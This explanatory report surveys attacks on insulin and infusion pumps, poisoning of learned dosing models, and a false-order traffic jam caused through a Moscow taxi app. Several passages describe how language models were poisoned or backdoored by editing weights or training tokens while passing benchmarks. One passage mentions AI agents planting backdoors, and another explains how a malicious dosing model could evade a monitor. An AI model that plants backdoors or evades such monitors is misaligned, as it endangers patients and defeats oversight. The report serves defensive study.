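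## Can a hacked medical device deliver a dangerous dose?

Some medical pumps have acted on any correctly formatted command they received, as researchers have shown repeatedly since 2011. An attacker may therefore be able to overdose a patient without facing any equivalent of the fraud model that a thief has to get past at a bank. There is no public record of a stranger harming a patient this way, but in at least one criminal case the victim's partner carried out the attack using the victim's own controller.

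### What is inside a pump

Many people with diabetes wear a pump that supplies insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. A small motor pushes the insulin from a reservoir through a thin tube under the skin. The pump gives a steady trickle all day and a larger dose, called a bolus, at meals. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar (hypoglycemia), which can lead to coma and death, while too little lets sugar and acids build up in the blood.

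*Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (Straw, Polamarasetty and Jaafar, 2026) describes a typical connected insulin system. A glucose sensor under the skin sends readings by radio to an app on the patient's phone, and the app tells the pump how much insulin to deliver. Other systems use a handheld controller instead of a phone.

The dosing software between the sensor and the motor can be very simple. A common formula for a mealtime dose is:

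dose = carbohydrate / ratio + (glucose − target) / correction factor

Suppose a patient is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and has a blood glucose of 180, with a target of 120. The doctor has set a carbohydrate ratio of 10 and a correction factor of 40, so the insulin dose is 60/10 + (180 − 120)/40 = 7.5 units. The software learned none of these numbers from data, but an attacker can still change the dose in several ways.

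| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker does | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Nothing | 7.5 units |
| Settings | Changes the ratio from 10 to 5 | 13.5 units |
| Inputs | Reports a meal of 100 grams | 11.5 units |
| Commands | Orders 25 units directly | 25 units |

A command attack uses only the pump's radio link and motor. It bypasses the sensor and the dosing formula, so it would work just as well on a pump whose doses are set by a learned model, or on one with no dosing software at all. The next section covers false sensor readings and learned dosing, which raise different problems.

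Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein and are usually connected to a network. *McAfee Enterprise ATR Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Globally Used B. Braun Infusion Pump* (McKee and Laulheret, 2021) describes one such system. Up to four pumps sit in a docking station, and a separate communication module links them to the hospital's computers. The hospital uses this module to update each pump's drug library, a list of drugs with their usual concentrations and dose limits. The limits are meant to catch mistakes, such as a nurse typing an extra zero. The pump also stores more than 1,500 other values that it doesn't show the user, including calibration numbers.

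### Two demonstrations in 2011

Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, experimented on his own equipment. *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking* (Robertson, 2011) reported that he could make his pump respond to a stranger's remote control, using hardware that anyone could buy. The attacker would have to be within a couple of hundred feet. Radcliffe also found that he could make two glucose monitors display old readings, and he thought a powerful antenna could do this from half a mile away.

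The half-mile figure applied to the monitors, but some news coverage applied it to the pump and claimed that hackers could kill people from that distance. *Hackers can kill Diabetics with Insulin Pumps from a half mile away* (Hanselman, 2011), a blog post by a pump user, rejected the claim in its own title. Radcliffe told Hanselman that he could change the pump's settings and pause it, which is dangerous but a narrower claim than the headlines made. *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk* (Robertson, 2011) reported that Medtronic made the pump.

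Barnaby Jack, of the security company McAfee, went further in October. At a conference in Miami, he took control of a pump from up to 300 feet away with a laptop and an ordinary radio antenna, according to The Washington Times (2011). ABC News' *Can Your Insulin Pump Be Hacked?* (2012) reports his claim that he could make any pump within that range empty its 300-unit reservoir, without knowing its ID number. He presumably meant any pump of the kind he had studied. The full reservoir is 40 times the dose in the example above. Jack kept his software and the details of the flaw to himself.

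*Hijacking an insulin pump* (Li, Raghunathan and Jha, 2011) reports laboratory attacks on a popular glucose monitoring and insulin delivery system.

### The MiniMed recall

In 2018, the researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts showed at a security conference that they could remotely make a Medtronic pump give a patient extra insulin. Medtronic did not recall the vulnerable MiniMed pumps until 2019.

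One weakness was in an optional remote control that lets users give themselves a dose discreetly. Medtronic (2018) acknowledged that someone nearby could copy the remote's radio signal and replay it later. The company listed six conditions for the attack to succeed, including that the user has switched on the remote feature, which is off by default. The attacker must be nearby when the user gives a dose and again for the replay, and the user must also ignore the pump's alerts. Most of these conditions make the attack harder for a stranger, but the alerts offer little protection to someone who is asleep.

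In June 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, published a recall notice for some Medtronic insulin pumps. According to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), an unauthorised person could connect wirelessly to a nearby pump and change its settings to deliver too much insulin or stop delivery. Medtronic could not update the affected pumps, so the only fix was to replace them. The FDA estimated that 4,000 patients in the US were using them (American Hospital Association, 2019). The worldwide number must have been higher, because the recall included models sold only in other countries.

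Rios and Butts thought the replacement effort had been far too slow. Techdirt's *Researchers Build App That Kills To Highlight Insulin Pump Exploit* (2019) describes how they built a phone app that worked as a universal remote for the vulnerable pumps, to show how easily someone could kill a patient. Medtronic at first only told users how to disable the key-fob remote feature. In October 2021 it told everyone who might still have one of the remotes to stop using it and return it.

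### Hospital pumps

Rios also found the flaw in the Symbiq, an intravenous pump from the US company Hospira. CISA's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, says that an attacker with remote access and elevated privileges could control the pump over a network. McKee and Laulheret add that the research showed how to alter the drug library and raise its dose limits. Raising a limit removes a check that might have stopped a wrong dose, though it doesn't by itself change anyone's dose. The FDA warned that an intruder on the hospital network could even change the dosage itself, according to the American Hospital Association (2015).

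Hospitals in the US and Canada used the Symbiq, but CISA does not say how many pumps were affected. Hospira had announced in 2013 that it would retire the model in May 2015, and the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps. Until they switched, hospitals could change a default password, close unused network ports or disconnect the pumps. If they disconnected the pumps, staff had to update every drug library by hand, which CISA warned was prone to entry errors. Disconnecting the pumps could therefore have replaced a small risk of attack with a larger risk of ordinary mistakes.

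McKee, Povolny and Laulheret (2021), working at McAfee, showed in *Overmedicated* that an attacker on the hospital's network could change how much of a drug a B. Braun Infusomat pump delivered while its screen still displayed the prescribed dose. The pump did not check who was sending it data. The attacker had to make the change while the pump was in standby, and it took effect the next time somebody used the pump.

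It isn't clear how many pumps were vulnerable. B. Braun attributed the problem to a small number of devices with older software, while McKee and colleagues thought hospitals were still using the vulnerable versions widely, but neither gave a figure. The company had already told customers about the flaws in May 2021 and explained how to get a patch. CISA's *B. Braun Infusomat Space Large Volume Pump (Update A)* (2021) lists further software updates.

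Official descriptions can make such an attack sound easier than it is. The B. Braun advisory initially describes the attack complexity as low, but in its detailed scores it rates four of the five flaws as highly complex to exploit. The higher rating seems closer to the truth, since the project took two senior researchers a significant amount of time. McKee and colleagues considered ransomware, which locks a hospital's computers until the hospital pays, a more likely threat for now.

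### The person holding the controller

Newer insulin pumps can be much harder for a stranger to command. Ly, Layne and colleagues (2019), in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump*, describe the Omnipod DASH, which encrypts its messages and, once activated, responds only to the controller paired with it. But *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*, a 2024 review, notes that authentication and encryption are optional in the wireless links that pumps and sensors use.

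Pairing ensures that a command comes from the right controller, but it does not check who is using that controller. In 2017, a woman in England carried out a command attack without any hacking. She used her partner's Bluetooth handset, which he had left downstairs, to give him a large dose of insulin while he was in bed. He noticed that the pump was running, disconnected it and called for help. She pleaded guilty, though she said she had not understood the consequences, and received a nine-month suspended sentence.

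Straw and colleagues argue that research on medical devices has focused on skilled outsiders and neglected partners, carers and relatives. These people can harm a patient through the device's ordinary controls. They may know the passcode, own the account or be able to threaten the patient into handing over the phone. Many home controllers have no password, because a forgotten one might delay life-saving treatment. Someone in the same house can also act repeatedly. Straw and colleagues describe a hypothetical abuser who gives slightly too much or too little insulin for months, causing confusion, mood swings or eventually damage to the eyes and kidneys. A doctor would probably find this harder to recognise than a single large overdose.

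An August 2025 recall concerned the iLet, an insulin pump made by Beta Bionics. According to the FDA's record, anyone holding the pump could get past the lock and passcode screens in some versions of its software. The iLet adjusts doses partly based on the meals its user announces. A false meal announcement could cause severe hypoglycemia, according to a copy of the recall entry on beudamed, a site that collects device records. There seems to have been no similar notice about access to an insulin pump in 2026.

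### Would anyone know?

The FDA knew of no patient harmed through the Symbiq flaw in 2015 or the MiniMed flaws in 2019. B. Braun had received no reports of attacks on its pumps by August 2021. These statements are fairly reassuring about large-scale attacks, but they only mean that nobody had reported a case, and nobody would report an attack without suspecting one.

There are usually more likely explanations than an attack. People who take insulin often have low blood sugar, and pumps sometimes fail on their own. Robertson noted in 2011 that the FDA had investigated hundreds of deaths possibly linked to drug pumps and had identified software and design errors as critical concerns. In August 2025, another recall entry on beudamed described a defect in two Tandem pumps that could cause unexpected automatic doses of insulin. An emergency department doctor might not be able to tell such a fault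 from an attack.

Evidence can also disappear. Straw and colleagues cite earlier murders by insulin pump in which the killer removed or discarded the pump when investigators arrived. None of these murders involved hacking.

They also tested whether investigators would recognise a pump as a possible weapon. At a UK security event, 21 volunteers, about half of them with police backgrounds, each had ten minutes to examine a staged death. The victim was a dummy wearing an insulin pump, which the fictional killer had used to deliver an overdose. The room contained 15 relevant devices, including glucose sensors, hidden trackers and radio equipment. The pump and sensors were among the devices participants most often missed. Only 46.7% knew what the pump was, and 33.3% what the glucose sensors were.

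These percentages are less reliable than they look. Straw and colleagues report results for 21 people, but some probably didn't answer, because 46.7% is 7 out of 15 and doesn't match any whole number out of 21. Only about one in ten participants worked in digital forensics. The exercise tested what people notice at a scene, which matters because a laboratory can't examine a pump that nobody collects. It didn't test what a laboratory would find in the pump's records, and Straw and colleagues don't report how many participants identified the overdose as the cause of death.

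The lack of known cases is weak evidence against a handful of fatal attacks, because investigators could have missed them all. Nobody has measured how often they recognise such attacks. If they recognise one in ten, an invented figure, the chance that they miss every attack is 59% for five attacks (0.9^5) and 0.5% for fifty (0.9^50). If they recognise only one in a hundred, the chance of missing all fifty rises to 61%, so even dozens could have gone unnoticed if investigators almost never look. The technical obstacles are probably a better reason to think that attacks by strangers have been very rare, though they don't apply to someone who lives with the patient.

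### What the attackers altered

| Case | What the attacker could change | Place of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Radcliffe's pump, 2011 | The pump's settings, or whether it was running | Settings and commands |
| Radcliffe's glucose monitors, 2011 | The readings on the display | Inputs |
| Jack's pump, 2011 | The dose order | Commands |
| Symbiq, 2015 | Dose limits and the pump's operation | Settings and commands |
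| Partner's handset, 2017 | The dose order | Commands |
| MiniMed remote control, 2018 | The dose order | Commands |
| MiniMed recall, 2019 | The pump's settings, or whether it was running | Settings and commands |
| B. Braun, 2021 | Stored values that affect delivery | Settings |
| iLet, 2025 | Meal announcements, or whether insulin was flowing | Inputs and commands |

The B. Braun attack comes closest to the popular idea of a hacked model, because it changed numbers stored in the device, which would stay wrong until somebody corrected them. But those numbers described the pump's hardware and didn't come from training. None of these attacks required changing learned parameters or training data.

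## What changes when a learned model sets the dose?

When a learned model sets the dose, an attacker can also change the dose by poisoning the model's training data or editing its parameters. Older attacks, such as supplying false sensor readings, still work. Researchers have produced dangerously wrong doses and predictions, but only with recorded data or simulated patients. There seems to be no public record of anyone harming a patient by corrupting a learned dosing model, perhaps partly because few marketed devices let such a model control a dose directly.

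### A closed loop and a false reading

A closed-loop insulin system, or artificial pancreas, has a glucose sensor, a controller and an insulin pump (*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, 2026). The controller is the software that chooses the dose. Each dose changes the patient's glucose, which changes the next reading and so the next dose. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental system that repeats this cycle every five minutes.

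The following numbers are an illustration, not clinical guidance. A patient's true glucose is 120 mg/dL, which is also the target, so the patient needs no extra insulin. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50. An attacker makes the controller receive a reading of 220:

dose = (220 − 120) / 50 = 2 units

glucose afterwards = 120 − (2 × 50) = 20

A blood glucose level below 70 counts as hypoglycemia, and a level of 20 could be fatal. A fixed cap of 0.5 units per dose would keep the level from falling below 95, which is still in the healthy range.

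But the cap applies only to each dose, and the loop keeps running. If the false reading stays at 220, the controller subtracts the insulin it has already given, calculates that 1.5 units are still needed and gives another 0.5. By the fourth cycle the patient has received the full 2 units without any dose exceeding the cap. The insulin can't be removed once given, and it can take up to six hours to act fully, so the patient may not feel much yet.

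| Safeguard | Insulin over four cycles | Glucose once the insulin has acted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 units | 20 |
| Cap of 0.5 units per dose | 2 units | 20 |
| The same cap, plus a limit of 1 unit in three hours | 1 unit | 70 |
| A second, honest sensor that stops delivery when the two disagree | 0 units | 120 |

The table ignores food and the glucose that the body itself produces.

None of this requires a learned model, because a false reading also makes a simple formula give the wrong dose. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes diabetes apps that base the dose on the glucose level a learned model predicts for 30 or 60 minutes ahead. Prediction helps because insulin acts slowly, so a system that waits for glucose to rise after a meal responds too late. But if the model predicts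 220 for a patient who will be at 120, the patient gets the same 2 units even though the sensor is working correctly. An attacker could cause that error by changing the model's parameters or its training data.

### Poisoned records and warfarin

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues ran an early experiment on poisoning a model that sets doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding if the dose is too high. They took a public dataset of 5,700 patients, kept those whose blood clotted at the intended speed, sampled 1,400 of their records, and trained the model on a third of these.

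The models were linear, so each predicted dose was a weighted sum of the patient's features plus a constant, much like the toy fraud score before its final step. There were 167 features, covering demographics, relevant genes and other medicines. The attacker could add fake patients to the training data and choose both their features and their doses, within the range of the real data. In the strongest attack, a program solved this problem:

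choose the fake records P to maximise the error of θ on real records,

where θ = the parameters that best fit the real records plus P

The program first copied real patients' records and moved the doses in the copies to the opposite end of the range. It then retrained the model, worked out which small changes to each fake record would most increase the model's error, made them, and repeated these steps until the error stopped growing.

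A simpler case shows why the attacker bothers with features. If a model just predicted the average dose, and 92 real patients took 30 mg a week while 8 fake ones took 100 mg, the prediction would be:

(92 × 30 + 8 × 100) / 100 = 35.6 mg

That is only 19% too high. But when a linear model has many features, its training data includes few real examples of very unusual patients, so fake records of such patients can tilt the model much further.

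Poisoning 8% of the training data changed the dose by 75.06% for half of the patients. I estimate from the size of the training set that this took only about 40 fake records. The results were worse when 20% of the data was poisoned.

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (ridge regression) | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
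| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

Ridge regression and LASSO are common ways to fit a linear model while discouraging large weights. Jagielski and colleagues describe some of these figures as averages, but their detailed results give them as quantiles, so it is safer to read each one as "at least" that much. The percentages don't show whether each dose was too high or too low, but a change of more than 100% must be an overdose because a dose can't fall below zero.

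The attacker didn't need the real training data but did know which features and learning algorithm the model used. When the researchers designed the fake records on a substitute dataset, the warfarin models' errors were 9% and 30% larger than when they used the real one.

Getting the fake patients into a real training set would be much harder. An outsider has little opportunity to do this when a hospital trains a model once, on records that researchers have checked, but has more when the model keeps learning from connected devices. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that hospitals often use the same equipment to collect data from many patients, so an attacker who controlled it for long enough could poison a model used to treat all of them.

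### Does cleaning the data help?

Jagielski and colleagues also invented TRIM, the filter described earlier, which keeps the examples that best fit the model. It starts from a random subset, then refits the model and reselects examples until nothing changes. In the 2018 tests, TRIM kept errors within 1% of those of models trained on clean data, and it took about 0.02 seconds on the warfarin records.

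That result now looks too optimistic. The 2018 attacker tried to do as much damage as possible and made no special effort to evade TRIM, but the stealthier poison described earlier can evade it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also point out that TRIM and most similar filters must be given the share of the data that is fake, which a hospital would not know. In one artificial example, TRIM began to fail when about 24% of the data was poisoned, even though the researchers had given it the exact share.

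They used real data on heart disease, but not on dosing, and found that the filters generally worked even less well for neural networks than for linear models. An attacker might be able to corrupt a quarter of the training data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that when a few suppliers make most of the sensors, one flaw can let an attacker compromise many of them with little extra effort. This is more plausible for glucose sensors than for warfarin records, which someone has to enter for each patient.

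### Fooling a glucose predictor

False readings can mislead a trained model immediately, before any retraining. The 2024 study by Elnawawy and colleagues used DreaMed Advisor Pro, an app that recommends insulin doses, as its example. The app's maker does not disclose its model, so the researchers attacked a published neural network that predicts glucose from recent readings, insulin, meals and other data. They assumed an attacker who could alter only the glucose readings in transit to the app, and who wanted the network to predict high glucose for a patient whose glucose was normal or low.

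*Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among the six patients in the original test, the attack turned a normal prediction into a high one 67.4% to 100% of the time during fasting and 44.2% to 97.9% of the time after meals, depending on the patient. Tests on six more patients also found large differences between patients. The most resistant patients tended to be those whose glucose was normally well controlled.

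These rates are less alarming than they look. The attacker's false readings were always high, at least 125 when fasting and 180 after a meal, and a model that receives high readings will usually predict high glucose. The simple formula above would have responded to all of them, so the failed attacks suggest that other information about the patient sometimes kept the learned model's prediction below the threshold. The rates also count a prediction just over the threshold the same as a wildly wrong one, although a predicted 126 would add only 0.12 units in the toy example. The experiment used recorded data, and no real or simulated patient received insulin.

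In *ReLUSyn*, Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that chose insulin doses. Its inputs were the last 37 glucose readings and 37 insulin doses, covering about three hours. Two more networks had learned the highest and lowest safe doses and blocked any dose outside that range. The attacker knew all the controller's weights and could change some of its inputs.

The attacker aimed for a dose just below the upper limit rather than trying to exceed it. The researchers described the network as a set of equations and used standard optimisation software to find the smallest input changes that would produce such a dose. The software found about 7,000 successful attacks in less than a second. Each one changes the network's output but would not necessarily harm a patient, since a single high dose within the limit might do no damage. The danger comes from repeated high doses, as in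 the four-cycle example.

### Medical advice from altered language models

Language models can also influence treatment when doctors or patients ask them about medicines. In 2024, Tianyu Han and colleagues planted false medical facts in a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. The model repeated the falsehoods but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. AI agents have since used even smaller edits to plant backdoors in image-safety models, changing as little as 0.0003% of the weights.

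In 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues found that replacing 0.001% of a language model's training tokens with medical misinformation made it more likely to give harmful answers. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would not have detected the poisoning. The researchers caught 91.9% of the harmful content with a separate program that compared the models' answers with a database of known medical relationships.

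Both studies concern what a model writes. A false statement about a drug can lead to a wrong dose only if somebody acts on it, so the risk to a patient is less direct than in an attack on an insulin controller. But one altered language model could mislead far more people.

### What is on the market

According to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025), the automated insulin delivery systems then on the market did not use machine learning. Some used model-predictive control, which forecasts glucose and picks the dose with the best expected result. Developers may combine this method with machine learning in future. Venugopalan and colleagues explain that neural networks in particular are treated with caution because people cannot easily check how a network reached its answer, and one bad dose could kill.

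Learned models advise on doses. In 2019, the FDA authorised d-Nav, which predicts the insulin dose a patient needs. A patient or an automated pump can then act on the recommendation.

Mitra and colleagues judged that 11 of 15 medical devices with machine learning were open to attacks through false data. They matched each device's type of model with published attacks, and the equipment connected to it with known security flaws. They did not attack any of the devices, and in several cases they had to guess the type of model because the manufacturer had not disclosed it. The 11 devices therefore still need to be tested, and some might resist the attacks. The researchers also used a language model to draft an attack on d-Nav, but they did not carry it out.

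For more than 65% of the authorised devices with machine learning, the manufacturer's public summary either gave no method for assessing security risks or gave one that Mitra and colleagues considered inadequate. Manufacturers may have done more than they published.

False data also reach these devices without any attacker, so a safeguard against false readings would be worth having anyway. The researchers found over 1,460 reports of problems with devices that use machine learning between 2015 and 2024, and about 61% involved poor or inaccurate inputs or missed diagnoses. One recall covered 126,271 units of the Dario glucose system because its Android app could log the same reading twice. Users of the system also reported readings well above those from other meters or hospitals.

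### How much can a monitor contain?

GlucOS lets people choose any learned dosing model, including one that might be malicious, and puts a separate monitor between the model and the pump. Every five minutes, the learned model and a much simpler formula each propose a dose. The formula uses only the current glucose level and the insulin still active in the body. The monitor adds up how much the learned model's doses have differed from the formula's over the past three hours, and reduces the dose if the total is too large.

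The limit is three hours' worth of background insulin, the steady supply a patient needs even without eating. If the patient in the earlier example needs 0.5 units an hour, the learned model can deliver up to 1.5 units more than the formula would. By simple arithmetic, that lowers glucose by 75, from 120 to 45. But the patient's body also releases glucose, which raises the level by 25 an hour if the pump pauses, so the extra insulin is offset after three hours. Because real insulin acts gradually, glucose should stay above 45.

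Venugopalan and colleagues tested the monitor on 21 simulated patients, using a malicious model that ordered ten times the proper dose. Without the monitor, the average time in the healthy blood sugar range of 70 to 180 mg/dL fell from 88.44% to zero, and the patients were hypoglycemic throughout. With the monitor, they spent 78.22% of the time in range, above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends.

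This is the best evidence that a device can contain a corrupted dosing model, but it omits time spent in hypoglycemia during the attack, the measure that matters most in an overdose. The researchers aimed to keep hypoglycemia below 4% of the time, but they report the attack's result only as time in range. The 22% of the time spent out of range could be mostly high glucose, which does damage slowly, or mostly low glucose, which can kill within hours.

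The monitor also restrains an honest model. The table shows the average time in range without an attack.

| Simulated patients | Learned model | Learned model with monitor | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 93.5% | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Adolescents | 85.2% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| Children | 86.6% | 85.4% | 77.3% |

The monitor only slightly reduced the learned model's advantage for adults and children. It removed most of that advantage for adolescents, so their doctors might reasonably prefer the formula alone.

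A tenfold overdose is a crude attack, and a monitor that compares the dose with a formula should detect it quickly. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that subtler attacks are possible but did not test them. A malicious model could stay just within the three-hour limit and deliver the insulin at the worst moment, such as before exercise, during which the body absorbs glucose without needing insulin. The limit would still keep repeated doses from building up indefinitely, which a cap on single doses does not.

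### When the monitor receives the same false reading

GlucOS assumes that the glucose sensor's readings are true. If an attacker sends the system a false reading of 220, the learned model and the formula both calculate that the patient needs insulin, so comparing them does not expose the attack. The attacker may not have to tamper with the sensor at all. Venugopalan and colleagues mention an attacker who chooses the amount of carbohydrate in the victim's meal so that true readings mislead the learned model. The formula should help in that case, because it does not predict what comes next.

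Another check in the system compares the change in glucose with the change the insulin should have caused. If glucose falls much faster than expected, the pump stops. This protects a patient who has become more sensitive to insulin, but a reading held falsely at 220 would make the patient look less sensitive. During 90 days of use by one person, the check found a mismatch 9% of the time. In the week the researchers examined, exercise caused all the longer mismatches.

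A better defence against false readings is to look for patterns that don't fit the patient. Elnawawy and colleagues tried three such detectors in their 2025 study. One caught 27.5% more false readings, and another 16.8% more, when trained only on the three patients who had best resisted the attack instead of all twelve. The third, a neural network, caught them all with either training set. But the attacker had designed the false readings only to fool the glucose predictor, not to get past a detector. An attacker who raised the readings slowly might escape detection more often.

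Patients and doctors are the last check on the dose. For two months, six students with diabetes used only GlucOS's alerts, which warn of hypoglycemia up to 15 minutes ahead. Their time in hypoglycemia fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. Only one person has let GlucOS's learned model control a pump, and the published results cover a single week. Nobody attacked the system in either case, and the alerts rely on the same sensor as the doses.

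Some apps ask the patient to approve each dose. That would stop an unexplained order for 25 units, but a patient who sees a glucose reading of 220 next to a recommendation of 2 units has no obvious reason to refuse. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that doctors may miss wrong predictions too, because patients vary widely and a doctor in an emergency may not know what is normal for a particular patient. They did not test how often doctors would notice.

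The drug also affects how easily someone can catch a wrong dose. Doctors normally check warfarin patients with blood tests and adjust the dose, which gives them evidence independent of the dosing model. A closed-loop insulin system can give several doses before anyone looks at it. A patient who feels shaky while the screen shows a glucose reading of 220 mg/dL could discover the false reading with a finger-prick test, but not while asleep.

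## Can an attack on a ride-hailing system jam a city?

False orders have jammed traffic in part of Moscow. On September 1, 2022, somebody sent dozens of cars from Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, to the same address in the west of the city, blocking the road for at least 40 minutes and perhaps for several hours. A ride-hailing service sends a car wherever a customer asks for one, so anyone who can place enough orders can direct some of a city's traffic without altering an AI model.

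### How an order becomes a car

When a passenger orders a ride, the service has to choose a car, give its driver a pickup point and suggest a route. According to Lei and Ukkusuri's *Adversarial Booking Attack for Autonomous On-demand Mobility Services*, large services such as Uber and Didi choose cars by batch matching, which means they collect the orders that arrive within a short time window and match them to free cars all at once.

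The program gives every possible pair of passenger i and car j a weight c, which might be the number of minutes the car needs to reach the passenger. It sets x to 1 for each pair it matches and to 0 for every other pair, so as to:

minimise the sum of c_ij × x_ij

The program can assign only one passenger to each car, and it has to serve as many passengers as it can. Suppose two cars are free when Anna and Boris each order a ride.

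| Order | Minutes from car 1 | Minutes from car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 4 |
| Boris | 3 | 9 |
| False order | 1 | 8 |

If the service dealt with Anna first, it would send her car 1, and Boris would wait 9 minutes for car 2. Batch matching sends car 2 to Anna and car 1 to Boris, which cuts the total wait from 11 minutes to 7. If an attacker adds the false order, the lowest total wait for two cars is 5 minutes, with car 1 going to the false order and car 2 to Anna. Boris doesn't get a ride, even though the program correctly found the lowest total.

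Services also move empty cars towards places that are running short of them. *A Queueing Network Approach to the Analysis and Control of Mobility-On-Demand Systems* (2014) treats this rebalancing as one of a taxi fleet's two tasks, alongside carrying customers. Learned models can supply the demand forecasts and travel times used in these decisions, and an attacker could in principle tamper with those models or poison their training data. An attacker can also place false orders, which work even if the dispatch system has no learned parts.

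### What happened in Moscow

The orders sent drivers to Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road that runs through the Fili district towards the city centre. Yandex confirmed the attack and said it affected "several dozen drivers", according to VICE's *Hackers Create Traffic Jam in Moscow by Ordering Dozens of Taxis*.

Other accounts give higher numbers. Holroyd's *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* reports hundreds of drivers, but also describes videos of dozens of taxis. A news item reposted in Bournemouth University CERT's *Anonymous hacks Russian Taxi App to create a huge traffic jam* (2022) gives 60 to 80. Holderith's *Hacked Russian Taxi App Orders Dozens of Cabs to the Same Address* (2022) repeats an allegation that the hackers ordered every cab in the area. Yandex had a reason to understate the attack, but its figure fits the videos and the count of 60 to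 80 better than "hundreds" does.

The reported durations differ even more. Yandex told VICE that it resolved the problem in less than an hour, and its drivers reportedly spent about 40 minutes in the jam. Holroyd, citing Forbes Russia, writes that the jam lasted more than two hours. Behr, in *How Hackers Caused a Traffic Jam in Moscow*, reports that the people who claimed responsibility for the attack said three hours, and the item reposted in Bournemouth gives four. The figures may differ partly because some measure how long the false orders lasted and others measure the congestion, which continues after the orders stop.

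### Why a jam outlasts the orders

Suppose a street can pass 50 cars every five minutes and normally carries 40. Sixty extra taxis arrive within five minutes:

cars left waiting = 40 + 60 − 50 = 50

After that, the street has room for 10 more cars every five minutes than normal traffic brings:

time to clear = (50 / 10) × 5 = 25 minutes

The result depends heavily on how busy the street was already.

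| Normal traffic per five minutes | Cars left waiting | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 5 minutes |
| 40 | 50 | 25 minutes |
| 45 | 55 | 55 minutes |
| 48 | 58 | 145 minutes |

On a nearly full street, the same sixty taxis cause a jam of more than two hours. It isn't clear which row is closest to what happened in Moscow, because Behr calls Kutuzovsky Prospekt an already busy street, while VICE describes a video of a long line of taxis on a road with otherwise light traffic.

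Real taxis also stop and wait for their passengers. Suppose the sixty taxis park along the street for 40 minutes, narrowing it so that only 30 cars can pass every five minutes. Normal traffic still brings 40 cars every five minutes, so the queue grows to 80 cars by the time the taxis leave and takes another 40 minutes to clear. The company could then truthfully report that its drivers were stuck for 40 minutes, and a newspaper could truthfully report that the jam lasted an hour and 20 minutes.

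The toy street has no junctions. In a real city, a long enough queue blocks the roads that feed into it, but drivers also take other routes when they see or hear of a jam. *Modeling Urban Taxi Services with e-hailings* (2018) models passenger matching and the movement of cars on city roads as one network of queues, but leaves out how individual people respond. Their response probably determines whether a jam on one road spreads. In Moscow, the jam seems to have stayed in one part of the city, and an attacker who wanted to stop traffic across the whole city would have to block many roads at once.

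### Did the attackers alter anything?

The day after the jam, an account using the name of the hacktivist collective Anonymous claimed the attack. According to Hackread's *Anonymous hacked Russian Yandex taxi app causing a massive traffic jam* (2022), Anonymous and the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group formed after Russia's invasion, both said they had carried it out together. Both had reason to take credit for a popular attack on a Russian company. Hackread published no technical evidence from either group, and Yandex did not say who was responsible.

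The method is also uncertain. Hackread, drawing on the Russian cyber policy expert Oleg Shakirov, reports that the hackers bypassed Yandex's security mechanisms and created bogus orders. Newsweek reports that Yandex had fixed the vulnerability that let them in. These accounts suggest that a flaw let someone create orders without the usual checks, but Yandex declined to give VICE any details.

Yandex changed its software after the attack. None of the accounts cited here describes the attackers changing it, though reports of the company's response could give that impression. Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022) reports that Yandex reworked its routing algorithm, while Yandex's statement to VICE refers to an improved algorithm for detecting and preventing such attacks. These may be two versions of the same Russian statement.

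The incident therefore looks like a command attack, which would have left any model unchanged. The matching program appears to have worked correctly, since its job is to find cars for orders and it found them. Some people might still call this an attack on the inputs, because an order is an input to the program. Judging by the word "improved", Yandex may already have had some way of detecting false orders. If that was a learned model, the attackers also evaded it.

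The National Law Review describes the jam as a new use of an old hacktivist tactic: flooding a system until nobody can use it. This is usually called a denial-of-service attack. Activists have also used it against websites and fax machines.

### Fifty passengers who never got in

In July 2025, about 50 people in San Francisco caused a similar pile-up without hacking anything. Riley Walz, a software engineer known for pranks, gathered them at dusk on a dead-end street, where they all ordered driverless Waymo cars at once. Nobody boarded the cars, according to KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025). Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee (SFist, 2025), so the prank cost about $250.

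Most of the details come from Walz, who made the prank public in October. Alphabet, which owns Waymo, did not comment. Hoodline (2025) places the street near Coit Tower, while SFist suggested it might be near the Presidio, on another side of the city. Hoodline also describes pictures of Waymo cars lined up bumper to bumper. Walz says Waymo eventually switched off all rides within two blocks until the next morning, and Bedigan (2025) also reports that the service shut down in the immediate area.

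Walz's group used their own accounts and a feature every customer has. This doesn't show how the Moscow attackers placed their orders, but it makes a more elaborate explanation unnecessary. If 50 ordinary orders can fill a street with cars, several dozen false ones can too, without anyone altering a model.

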